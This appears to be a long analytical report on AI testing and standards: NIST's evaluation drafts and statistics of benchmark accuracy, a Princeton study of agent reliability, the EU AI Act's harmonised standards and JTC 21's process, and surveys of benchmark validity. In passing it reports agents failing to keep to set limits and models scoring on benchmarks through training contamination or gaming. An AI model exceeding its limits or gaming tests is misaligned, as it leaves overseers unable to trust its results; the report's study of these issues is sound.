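NFHA's letter doesn't name the models or give any results, so it isn't evidence that a particular model steers buyers. The point about objectives doesn't depend on those results, because a benchmark can't detect a difference that its scoring ignores. In the trial, automated scoring also missed invented content and faulty prompt templates, which people found by reading the raw data. The evaluation would also break if the company behind the grading model withdrew it.

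NFHA and 17 co-signing organisations want NIST to recommend that testers in high-stakes fields check for both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The two require different tests. For disparate treatment, a tester could send 200 pairs of identical requests in which only the buyer's stated race differs, and compare the recommendations. A model could pass that test and still produce a disparate impact, for instance by favouring buyers who already live in expensive postcodes. To detect that, the tester would have to compare results across a realistic mix of buyers.

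The signatories also want testers to record whether a benchmark can detect such differences, and to keep monitoring systems after launch. Several of their proposals use the word "require," but NIST can't require anything in voluntary guidance. It could still add the proposals as recommendations, and testers who ignored them would then be expected to explain why.

### Agents that succeed only sometimes

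NIST's draft focuses on what models can do, though it notes that many of its practices also apply to qualities such as robustness. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that this focus neglects reliability. NIST's own risk framework treats "valid and reliable" as the foundation for every other characteristic of trustworthy AI, yet benchmarks mostly measure accuracy.

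Two AI agents can have the same accuracy score but behave very differently. Suppose each attempts the same ten tasks five times and averages 70%. One agent always completes the same seven tasks and always fails the other three. The other has a 70% chance of completing each task on every attempt, so its chance of completing a given task all five times is $0.7^5$, or about 17%. The first agent's owner can give the three hard tasks to a person, but the second agent's owner can't safely give it any of the ten.

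The Princeton researchers ran 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through more than 500 benchmark runs. They measured four things:

- consistency: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task
- robustness: how well it copes with rewording, altered data and technical faults
- predictability: whether it can tell when it is likely to fail
- safety: whether it keeps to set limits, and how much harm it does when it doesn't

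Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The researchers used a small set of benchmarks and call their findings preliminary. The study predates 2026 models, so it doesn't show whether the gap has persisted.

Some of the apparent unreliability came from the benchmarks. The answer key for τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, contained errors, so an agent that was confident and right could lose marks for overconfidence. When the researchers used only tasks they had checked, predictability scores rose for almost every agent.

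The researchers want NIST to make reliability a separate objective and repeated runs a basic requirement. This would fill a gap in the ARIA pilot, which scored applications on the characteristic "valid and reliable" without giving them the same requests over days or weeks. Someone would still have to decide what reliability covers. The researchers count safety as part of it but leave safety out of their overall reliability score, while NIST's framework treats safety as a separate characteristic.

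### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

Repeated runs also matter for the margin of error. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions that the benchmark represents.

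Take a benchmark of 100 questions. A model always answers 70 of them correctly, always gets 20 wrong, and has an even chance on the last 10. Its average is 75% for both quantities, but the uncertainty differs. If the model answers each of the $n$ questions $k$ times, the standard errors are

$$\text{SE}_{\text{benchmark}} = \sqrt{\frac{W}{nk}} \qquad\qquad \text{SE}_{\text{generalized}} = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/k}{n}}$$

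where $W$ is the variation in the model's answers to the same question, averaged over the questions, and $B$ is the variation between questions in its chance of success. Here $W = 0.025$ and $B = 0.1625$, which gives these margins of error at 95% confidence:

| Quantity | Each question asked once | Each question asked ten times |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | ±3.1 points | ±1.0 point |
| Generalized accuracy | ±8.5 points | ±8.0 points |

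Asking the same questions again makes the estimate of benchmark accuracy much more certain but barely helps with generalized accuracy, because most of the uncertainty in generalized accuracy comes from which questions the benchmark's makers wrote. Only more questions would reduce that uncertainty much. The usual shortcut, dividing the standard deviation of the results by $\sqrt{n}$, gives ±8.5 points for a single run. NIST says this method is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy.

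The choice between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can decide whether one model beats another. Suppose a rival always answers 75 questions correctly, always gets 15 wrong and has an even chance on the other 10, for an average of 80%. After ten runs, it is clearly ahead on this benchmark. But if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the standard error of the difference in generalized accuracy is about 5.5 points, so the 5-point lead could easily be due to which questions were chosen. A buyer who wants good answers to new questions should compare the models on generalized accuracy.

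NIST also applied generalized linear mixed models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. This statistical method estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. It often gave narrower margins of error, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It also revealed patterns that averages hide. For example, a group of models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles. Their results varied more between questions on the table problems than on the logic puzzles, but they were less likely to answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next.

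NIST lets evaluators choose between the two kinds of accuracy and asks only that they state which one they used. Neither kind establishes what the questions measure. Elsewhere, NIST gives the example of people who claim to have measured mathematical reasoning when they have measured accuracy on maths problems. Generalized accuracy would extend that result to similar problems, but not to reasoning in general.

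### Designing a whole assessment

AI 200-2 covers more than benchmarks. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes an assessment made up of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts an organisation wants to measure. *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) lists the framework's four stages: articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate.

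A hospital that wants software to write up doctors' appointments might use the stages like this:

1. Articulate and organize: the hospital decides that the software should save doctors time without losing facts that affect patients' safety.
2. Define and construct: it divides "a safe record" into blocks, such as allergies, doses and invented statements. For events, it chooses 200 appointments with actors and a two-week trial in one clinic. Its tools are a checklist for nurses and a log of doctors' corrections.
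3. Apply and measure: 50 of the acted appointments mention an allergy, and the software records 49 of them. In the clinic, doctors spend four minutes correcting each record, compared with five minutes writing their own.
4. Synthesize and interrogate: the hospital asks what the results support. One miss in 50 is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 9% (at 95% confidence), and the doctors saved only a minute per patient.

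The hospital might reasonably reject the software or ask for a larger trial. Another hospital that mainly wanted shorter waiting times could get the same results and approve it. NIST's framework has no pass mark that would prevent this, although somebody should at least notice the 9% during the final stage.

Putting the objectives first avoids one weakness of the ARIA pilot, in which NIST matched its questions to "valid and reliable" after it had the answers. Using several kinds of event also makes it harder to substitute one convenient test for a full evaluation. But NIST still hasn't settled the basic terms. In August 2026, a year after its outline, it was again asking the public how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

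### The case for leaving objectives open

NIST says it avoids detailed methods because AI changes too quickly and its uses differ too much. A test that suits a hospital's records would be of little use to a bank. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, praised NIST for offering a framework "rather than mandating prescriptive TEVV methods". TechNet's members include leading AI developers, who would have to pay for any prescribed tests, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. Others in the industry want more detail. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit supported by AI companies, called for separate, detailed guidance on advanced general-purpose systems in its *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025).

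Marks, a risk consultant, worries that organisations get good at showing they completed an assessment without showing they assessed the right risk. NIST's draft warns of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target. A single official list of tests would give every developer the same target.

There is also a political argument against NIST choosing the objectives for everybody's tests. NIST belongs to the executive branch, and the White House has already told it to remove references to diversity and misinformation from its risk framework. If NIST chose the objectives, each new administration could change what counted as a good result. Shared rules on sampling or margins of error are much harder to manipulate for political ends.

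An organisation that wants a good result often chooses the test's objective itself. A landlord that tests its chatbot only for speed and politeness can follow the rest of NIST's advice without ever checking for discrimination. Good documentation would reveal the omission only to a reader who thought to look for it.

NFHA's proposal is a reasonable answer to this. It would apply mainly where civil rights law already forbids discrimination, so NIST would be reminding testers of an aim that legislators had already chosen, rather than inventing one or setting a pass mark. The political argument is weaker in these fields, although an administration could still delete the reminder.

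When a task has agreed answers, NIST is willing to define nearly every part of the test. In July 2026 it launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme, which starts with quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST supplies the data, measures and scoring, and keeps the test data away from developers. Experts can usually agree on what a video shows, but there is no similar agreement on what is fair.

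### From a NIST draft to an international standard

Unlike AI 800-2, AI 800-3 and AI 200-2, the TEVV outline is intended to become a formal standard. It is part of a pilot project in which NIST writes "zero drafts", early proposals that it hands over to standards bodies. NIST aims to speed up the slow process of setting standards and involve people who don't usually take part.

According to Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, the public can contribute while NIST chooses a topic, after it releases an outline, and after it releases a draft. Anyone can send comments by email. NIST will then submit the draft to INCITS/AI, a private-sector-led committee that represents the United States in international work on AI standards. If INCITS/AI agrees, it will propose the draft to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI subcommittee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC. SC 42 can accept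 or decline the project.

If SC 42 takes it up, its members will decide the text by consensus, and NIST expects to have "no greater influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor". The members could rewrite NIST's definition of testing or drop its warning that some aims may never be fully testable.

That stage is some way off. On 30 July 2026, NIST still listed the TEVV document as an outline, although it had released a full draft of the pilot's other document, on describing AI models and datasets to the public. The Cloud Security Alliance says a task group in NIST's AI consortium is now working on the TEVV draft. NFHA and the Princeton researchers commented on AI 800-2, which isn't part of the pilot, so their points would reach SC 42 only if somebody raised them again.

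## The European Union's harmonised standards

NIST's documents on testing are voluntary, and any international standard developed from them will be too. The EU's standards are also voluntary, but the EU gives some of them legal force. Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and people must be able to oversee it effectively. The Act doesn't specify how accurate a tool for sorting job applications must be, or what a recruiter must be able to do to oversee it effectively. The EU leaves most of those details to harmonised standards, which private standards bodies write at the European Commission's request.

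Since 1985, EU legislators have written much of the bloc's product law by setting "essential requirements" and leaving committees of experts to work out the technical details. The method suits lifts and toys because engineers broadly agree on what makes a cable or a small part dangerous. The AI Act also applies it to fundamental rights, but people agree much less about how to measure discrimination or a loss of privacy.

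### From a legal requirement to a published standard

In February 2026, the European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A standard goes through six stages:

1. Request: the Commission asks the standards bodies to cover particular parts of a law. It made its first request for the AI Act in 2023, before the Act had passed, and replaced it in 2025. The request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.
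2. Drafting: a committee called JTC 21 writes the text. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, set it up in June 2021, and experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend to explain the law, but they don't write the text or vote on it.
3. Enquiry: the national standards bodies circulate the draft for comment. Anyone can comment at this stage.
4. Formal vote: the national bodies approve or reject the final text.
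5. Assessment: the Commission checks whether the standard does what the Act and the request call for.
6. Citation: the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard its legal effect.

A member state or the European Parliament can still object after citation. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, restrict it or withdraw it.

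The Commission assesses standards against a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and avoid interpreting the law, and its tests should be reproducible and give objectively verifiable results. These criteria are hard to satisfy together when the law says "appropriate". JTC 21 would be interpreting that word if it wrote that a system must recognise 95% of faces, but it would leave companies a great deal of choice if it told them to pick a suitable measure and target.

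Another criterion is that requirements should apply to a product's design and properties, not to a company's competence or resources. That works for a lift, but many of the AI Act's duties concern people. A committee that followed this criterion strictly would turn organisations' duties into properties of software, as Promptfoo did in its unofficial presets.

The Commission tried out the checklist in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together.

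### The presumption of conformity

Once the European Commission has cited a standard, the law presumes that a system meeting it also meets the matching legal requirements. The Commission explains that, in practice, this moves the burden of proof. Suppose a company sells exam-marking software that follows a cited standard on accuracy. An authority that thinks the software is too inaccurate has to show that the software breaks the law. If the company had used its own method, the company would have to show that the method was good enough.

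The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act main document and annexes* limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act. This annex is also a mapping, but national bodies have had a chance to comment on it and the Commission has reviewed it.

Instead of following a harmonised standard, a company can use an international standard or its own tests, provided it can show that its system meets the Act. For most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, the company assesses its own system whether or not it follows a harmonised standard. For biometric systems, Article 43 lets a company choose to assess its own system if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, but otherwise it generally has to bring in an outside body. Following a harmonised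 standard can therefore spare the company outside scrutiny as well as legal doubt, which makes a weak standard riskier for biometric systems.

International standards aren't always a good substitute for harmonised ones. The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, and ruled it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement because the two differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what a management system is for. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may have done a lot of useful work, but it doesn't gain the presumption of conformity with the Act.

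The Commission can also write its own "common specifications" if a harmonised standard is late or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so, though it was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### The standards available in late 2026

The table shows the main standards for high-risk systems. The letters "pr" mark a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
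| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft circulated in mid-2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | Under development in July 2026 |
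| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | Under development in July 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Under development in July 2026 |

The July positions come from Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, and a Commission decision gave it legal effect three months later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. EN 18286 appears to be the only standard the Commission has cited for the Act so far. A company can therefore rely on the presumption for its quality management system, but not for its software's accuracy or for human oversight.

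The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but hardly any of the standards were ready, so the EU postponed the requirements in the July amendment that also added two bans. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that legislators separated the AI changes from a wider package so that the new dates would take effect in time. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education. For AI built into products already covered by their own EU safety laws, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

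The new dates may still be tight. EN 18286 took about a year to get from its enquiry draft to citation. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be ready around May 2027, seven months before the first duties apply. A standard whose enquiry began after December 2026 would not be ready before those duties apply.

### Quality management as compliance

EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work. The enquiry draft in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has clauses on staff roles, competence, data management, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. An informative annex describes how to consult the people a system might affect. JTC 21 explains in the draft that "quality" can be understood here as compliance with the parts of the Act that apply to providers, the companies that develop AI systems or sell them under their own name.

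That meaning is narrower than the everyday one. A company could have an excellent system for tracking its legal duties and still sell mediocre software. But with this definition, JTC 21 avoids a recurring mistake in automated test packs, which is to treat an organisation's duties as properties of its software. Under the clause on roles, for example, an auditor would look for the names of the people in charge instead of sending prompts to a chatbot.

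The draft also has clauses on a company's resources and the competence of its staff, which a standard shouldn't regulate according to the Commission's checklist. The Commission still cited the standard, presumably because the Act itself makes quality management a duty of the company. This suggests officials don't apply the checklist mechanically, which is reassuring for the later standards.

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The announcement says the standard translates legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". An auditor checking these processes can verify that a company has a procedure for handling incidents and can read its records of past ones, but as with AI Verify's checklists, neither the procedure nor the records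 show how the company's software behaves.

### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". The legislators didn't specify who makes that judgement or how much risk is acceptable.

JTC 21 answers the first of these questions in its draft standard, which the standards bodies published as CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The provider does the judging. It must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the committee "does not specify acceptable risk levels". A provider following the draft would work roughly like this:

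1. Its top managers adopt a policy for deciding what risk is acceptable.
2. It sets criteria for individual risks and for the overall risk that remains.
3. It lists what could go wrong when people use the system as intended, or misuse it in foreseeable ways.
4. It estimates each risk from the probability of harm and its severity.
5. It tests the system according to a written plan, sometimes in real conditions.
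6. It reduces the risks, compares what remains with its criteria, and keeps the records in a risk management file.

The draft therefore sets out a documented process that includes testing, but the provider chooses the threshold. Suppose two companies sell software that screens applications for social housing. Both could follow the same steps and document them equally well, even if one accepts wrongly rejecting 1 eligible family in 1,000 and the other accepts 1 in 50. In a city with 20,000 eligible families, the first company's limit allows 20 wrongful rejections and the second company's allows 400.

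The draft would limit the second company's choice of error rate, because providers have to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which JTC 21 defines as what people currently accept as good practice. If most competitors wrongly reject 1 family in 1,000, an authority could reasonably ask why 1 in 50 is acceptable. This safeguard is weakest when a product is so new that it has no competitors to compare it with, or when the whole industry performs badly.

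JTC 21 based the draft on established methods for product safety. The draft takes its definition of a risk management file from the standard for medical devices, which also lets the manufacturer decide what level of risk is acceptable. This is reasonable because the acceptable level depends on a product's benefits. A surgeon might accept a serious risk from a device that saves dying patients, but not from a thermometer. A single limit for all AI systems would ignore such differences.

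Discrimination is harder to fit into this method than physical injury. For example, a company might make software that watches students during online exams and reports suspected cheating, and decide that it can accept falsely reporting 2% of honest students. In tests, the software falsely reports 7% of honest students from a minority that makes up 5% of the total, and 1.2% of the other honest students. The overall rate is $0.95 \times 1.2\% + 0.05 \times 7\% \approx 1.5\%$, so the software meets the company's criterion, but a court might still find that it discriminates.

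A company could avoid this by setting a separate criterion for each group. In an annex on criteria for interference with fundamental rights, JTC 21 points out that the protection of rights varies. But the annex is "informative", which in standards work means it offers guidance but no requirements.

### Human oversight and accuracy

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, interpret its output correctly, overrule that output and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's level of risk, its autonomy, and where and how it is used. The provider can build the measures into the system or list them for the customer to carry out.

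To convert this into a standard, JTC 21 has to decide what evidence shows that oversight is effective. A tester can easily check a stop button by pressing it and timing the result, but it is much harder to test whether people notice the system's mistakes. One method would be a trial in which 60 caseworkers each review 20 of the system's recommendations, five of which are deliberately wrong. Most people would probably call the oversight effective if the caseworkers caught an average of four of the five errors, but not if they caught only one, and someone would have to decide whether two or three is enough.

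The committee could require the trial and set a minimum result in the standard, require the trial but let each provider choose the minimum, or require only a written plan for oversight. Under the last option, a provider could meet the standard without learning whether its customers' staff catch any mistakes.

The draft on oversight, prEN 18229-3, was still under development in July. JTC 21 had planned to cover logging, transparency and oversight in one document, and its May draft on risk management still refers to that document as a source of requirements. The committee has since divided the subjects among three parts, and part 1 now covers only logging, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Unless JTC 21 corrects the reference, companies that follow it will find rules on logging but none on oversight.

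Even a strict standard would cover only part of human oversight. A provider can design a clear screen and a working override, but it doesn't control its customer's staffing. If a benefits office gives one person 400 recommendations to review in an eight-hour day, that person has 72 seconds for each. The Act makes staffing the customer's duty, so a provider's compliance with the standards can't show that the customer has met it.

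The title of prEN 18281, which deals with accuracy in computer vision, refers to "evaluation methods". Such methods set out how to count errors but usually don't specify how many are acceptable. A shared method would still help buyers compare systems. Article 15 requires providers to state their system's accuracy in its instructions, but the figures are hard to compare when each company measures accuracy differently. One company might count a blurred photograph as an error, while another leaves it out. With a shared method, a hospital could tell which of two scanners misses fewer tumours, then decide whether the better one is good enough.

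The draft on bias, prEN 18283, has a broader title, which includes "concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias". If JTC 21 lets companies choose from a list of measures, a company could pick the one that makes its product look best, much as each side in the COMPAS dispute chose the measure that supported its case. New York City's fixed formula prevents this, but JTC 21 has a harder task because its standards apply to exam software and border checks as well as hiring.

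### The complaint about JTC 21

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that investigates business lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that AI standard-setting was "dominated by a few large companies" and that large technology firms had too many seats on JTC 21. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of the committee's experts and make consultants name their clients. It also asked for public minutes and working documents, and for a better balance of interests on the committee.

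The Commission replied that it holds no official statistics on the members' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. But the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire, which found that civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also defended industry's central role, saying that the work calls for technical skill and that companies are the main users of the standards.

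The questionnaire doesn't settle the dispute. A self-employed consultant who works mainly for technology firms could sincerely answer "independent", which is why the group wanted consultants to name their clients. A headcount is also a poor guide to influence. Two engineers whose employer pays them each to spend 20 hours a week on standards contribute four times as many hours as ten academics who can each spare one hour a week.

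Civil society groups take part in the work. The EU funds four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers in all kinds of standard-setting.

| Organisation | Whom or what it represents | Average EU funding per year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards | Small and medium-sized companies | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk, quality management and conformity assessment |
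| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | The environment | €833,000 | Mostly follows the work from a distance |
| European Trade Union Confederation | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

Other groups take part, including the children's rights charity 5Rights and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. The Commission acknowledges that such organisations struggle with the cost and length of the process and lack expertise in standards. The sums in the table have to cover every product the EU regulates, so the amount for AI is probably modest.

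### Drafts, minutes and the right to read the law

The complaint also raised the question of when a standard becomes law. In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the James Elliott case that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor how the standards bodies develop it. In 2024, in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org, the court found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards.

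The Commission accepts both rulings, including its duty to monitor the drafting. But it says that a standard becomes part of EU law, and so must be disclosed, only once the Commission has cited it. It argues that a draft has no legal effect before then, and that disclosing the preparatory papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards. The experts also follow a code of conduct under which they may reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants" without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

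This position is legally coherent, but it makes the reasons for a rule hardest for the public to see while they can still change it. The enquiry lets people read and comment on a draft, but it doesn't show them who proposed a weaker clause, or who argued against it and lost.

In a letter of April 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted that the court had not ruled on minutes, agendas or lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about the legal means the Commission could use to demand more openness (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

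European Ombudsman Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable. The Commission also reviewed the content of standards before approving them and was working to involve civil society more. But Anjinho encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested several ways to do so, though the Ombudsman can't force the Commission to follow these suggestions.

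Adach (2026) reports in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* that the Commission has proposed a new law on European standardisation, with added rules on transparency and inclusiveness. Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, campaigns for open-source software and welcomes the proposal. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it, so it may come too late for many of the draft AI standards.

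### Permission to skip the final vote

By October 2025 the standards were badly late, and the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. They told JTC 21 to set up a small group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided that a draft that did well in the enquiry could be published without a formal vote.

The new rule's treatment of comments matters more than the loss of a vote. Normally a committee can use the comments from the enquiry to improve a draft before the national bodies vote on it. Under the new rule, if a draft skips the vote, JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. Suppose a disability group points out during the enquiry that a test for hiring software leaves out applicants who use screen readers. If the draft is otherwise popular, the standards bodies could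 publish it without fixing the gap. The Commission could still refuse to cite it, but would then have to wait even longer for a standard.

CEN and CENELEC reply in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* that the measure is temporary and that they took it in consultation with the organisations representing consumers, workers and other groups. The small drafting group must send each text to the full working group for final comments, and the enquiry remains open to everyone. They also say JTC 21 has attracted the widest participation of any European work on AI standards.

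These are fair points, but delay also causes problems. Companies that have to obey the Act without standards must guess what it requires, and the smaller ones can least afford lawyers to help them. The first standard, EN 18286, doesn't seem to have needed the shortcut, since CEN's catalogue lists a vote on its formal approval as closing in June 2026. The shortcut is more likely to matter for the later, more contentious drafts on oversight, accuracy and bias.

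### Delegating judgements about rights

Corporate Europe Observatory also commissioned a paper from an outside lawyer, who argued that standard-setting must follow the rule-of-law principles in the EU's treaty and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. On this view, the public should be able to see and take part in the process because the resulting standards have legal effect.

A broader legal argument concerns the delegation of value judgments to technical committees. How much risk of wrongful rejection a family should bear is a question of values that knowledge of software can't answer. Legislators who decide it can be voted out, and courts give their reasons in public and can be overturned by a higher court. Members of a technical committee face neither check, and once the Commission has cited their standard, the presumption of conformity makes their decision harder to challenge.

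The Commission replies that it stays in control because it writes the request for a standard and decides whether to cite the result. Member states and the Parliament can also object afterwards. The Commission's rejection of ISO/IEC 42001 shows that these checks are real, but they work better against a standard that contradicts the Act than against one that gives a vague word a questionable meaning. The Commission also says it can't interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets its legal objectives, and a choice between two measures of bias can easily pass as technical.

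The draft on risk management complicates the argument, because in it JTC 21 mostly avoids the judgement that critics fear and leaves it to the provider's managers. Those managers have a commercial interest in the decision, and they make it further from public view than a committee would. The committee still makes some important choices about values. For instance, by defining risk as a combination of probability and severity, it treats an interference with someone's rights as something a company can estimate and weigh.

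Such a standard is better in several ways than leaving each company to do as it likes. A company has to write its criteria down and keep them on file, so an authority can see whether it changed them after a bad test result. Companies also have to consider the same kinds of harm and use the same vocabulary, which makes their files easier to compare. In practice, the alternative is often an unofficial test pack like Promptfoo's, whose mapping didn't go through a public enquiry and which no government can formally object to.

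The remaining weakness is that few people will see the criteria. Authorities can demand a provider's technical documentation, but the Act doesn't require the provider to publish it. A family rejected by the housing software could learn from the standard that the company had to set a limit on wrongful rejections, but not whether that limit was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 50. If companies had to publish that number, the EU could keep its flexible standards and still let the people affected dispute the judgement.

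## What surveys of AI benchmarks show

The tests and mappings described so far are single cases, and they may not be typical, since unusual cases tend to attract attention. Several research teams have examined hundreds of tests at once. They mostly studied benchmarks and measures from academic papers, not compliance tools like Promptfoo's presets. Their results show how researchers usually build tests, but give only indirect evidence about how companies check principles.

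### How well researchers justify their benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, narrowed them to 522. Then 29 experts read those, kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed list of questions about each paper.

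| What the experts looked for | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| A definition of the quality under test | 78.2% |
| Evidence or argument that the benchmark is a valid measure of it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar qualities | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| Random sampling of at least some test items | 17.1% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results | 16.0% |
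| Complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The first row includes definitions of contested qualities, which made up almost half of the definitions. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a definition that most researchers would accept. Tests of alignment, which are the closest to AI principles, often measured contested qualities. "Harmlessness", for instance, has no agreed definition, but a benchmark's makers can still state which one they chose.

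The count in the second row is also generous, because the experts included papers whose authors only suggested that their design reflected what users want. About 39% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever data were easy to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of questions from a maths exam that bans calculators. The examiners pick numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it does with larger ones.

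The review has its own measurement problems. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between the rows therefore mean little, but coding errors are unlikely to explain why the figure for statistical comparison is as low as 16%. NIST's guidance on accuracy is meant to improve that practice. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. A separate review for the European Commission's research centre found nine systemic problems with AI benchmarking, including poor construct validity and opportunities for gaming, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026).

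### From "reasoning" to a pencil problem

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Its makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning, and they chose school maths word problems as the task. The software awards a point if the final answer exactly matches the answer key.

A GSM8K item might read, "A shop sells pencils in boxes of 12. Ana buys four boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have left?" A model gets the point for answering 33. It might answer incorrectly because it misread the question, chose the wrong steps, or chose the right steps but multiplied incorrectly. Only choosing the wrong steps is clearly a failure of reasoning. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator to reduce arithmetic errors, but other testers may not, so Bean and colleagues would build the calculation into the scoring.

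A model could also earn the point without reasoning if it had seen the answer in training. Scores dropped significantly when researchers tested models on new questions of the same kind, which suggests this had happened.

Bean and colleagues still consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of how well models do school maths. They object to people reading the score as a measure of logical reasoning in general. GSM8K is a relatively easy case, because everybody agrees on the correct answers to its problems.

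### Which principles have measures

Rismani and colleagues took 791 measures from 257 papers and sorted them under 11 ethics principles. The last row of the table groups the seven principles with the fewest measures.

| Principle | Measures | What researchers mostly assess |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 367 | The model or its output (87.5%) |
| Transparency | 167 | The model or its output (67.7%) |
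| Privacy | 112 | The input data (63.4%) |
| Trust | 84 | How users interact with the output (96.4%) |
| Responsibility, sustainability, dignity, solidarity, beneficence, non-maleficence, and freedom and autonomy | 79 in total | How users interact with the output (62.0%) |

Accountability and human oversight don't appear in the table because neither has its own category. The closest categories are probably "responsibility" and "freedom and autonomy", both in the bottom row. Some relevant measures may be under other headings. For example, the collection includes a count of how often people accept a system's suggestions, which would be useful evidence about oversight. But there are very few established measures of accountability.

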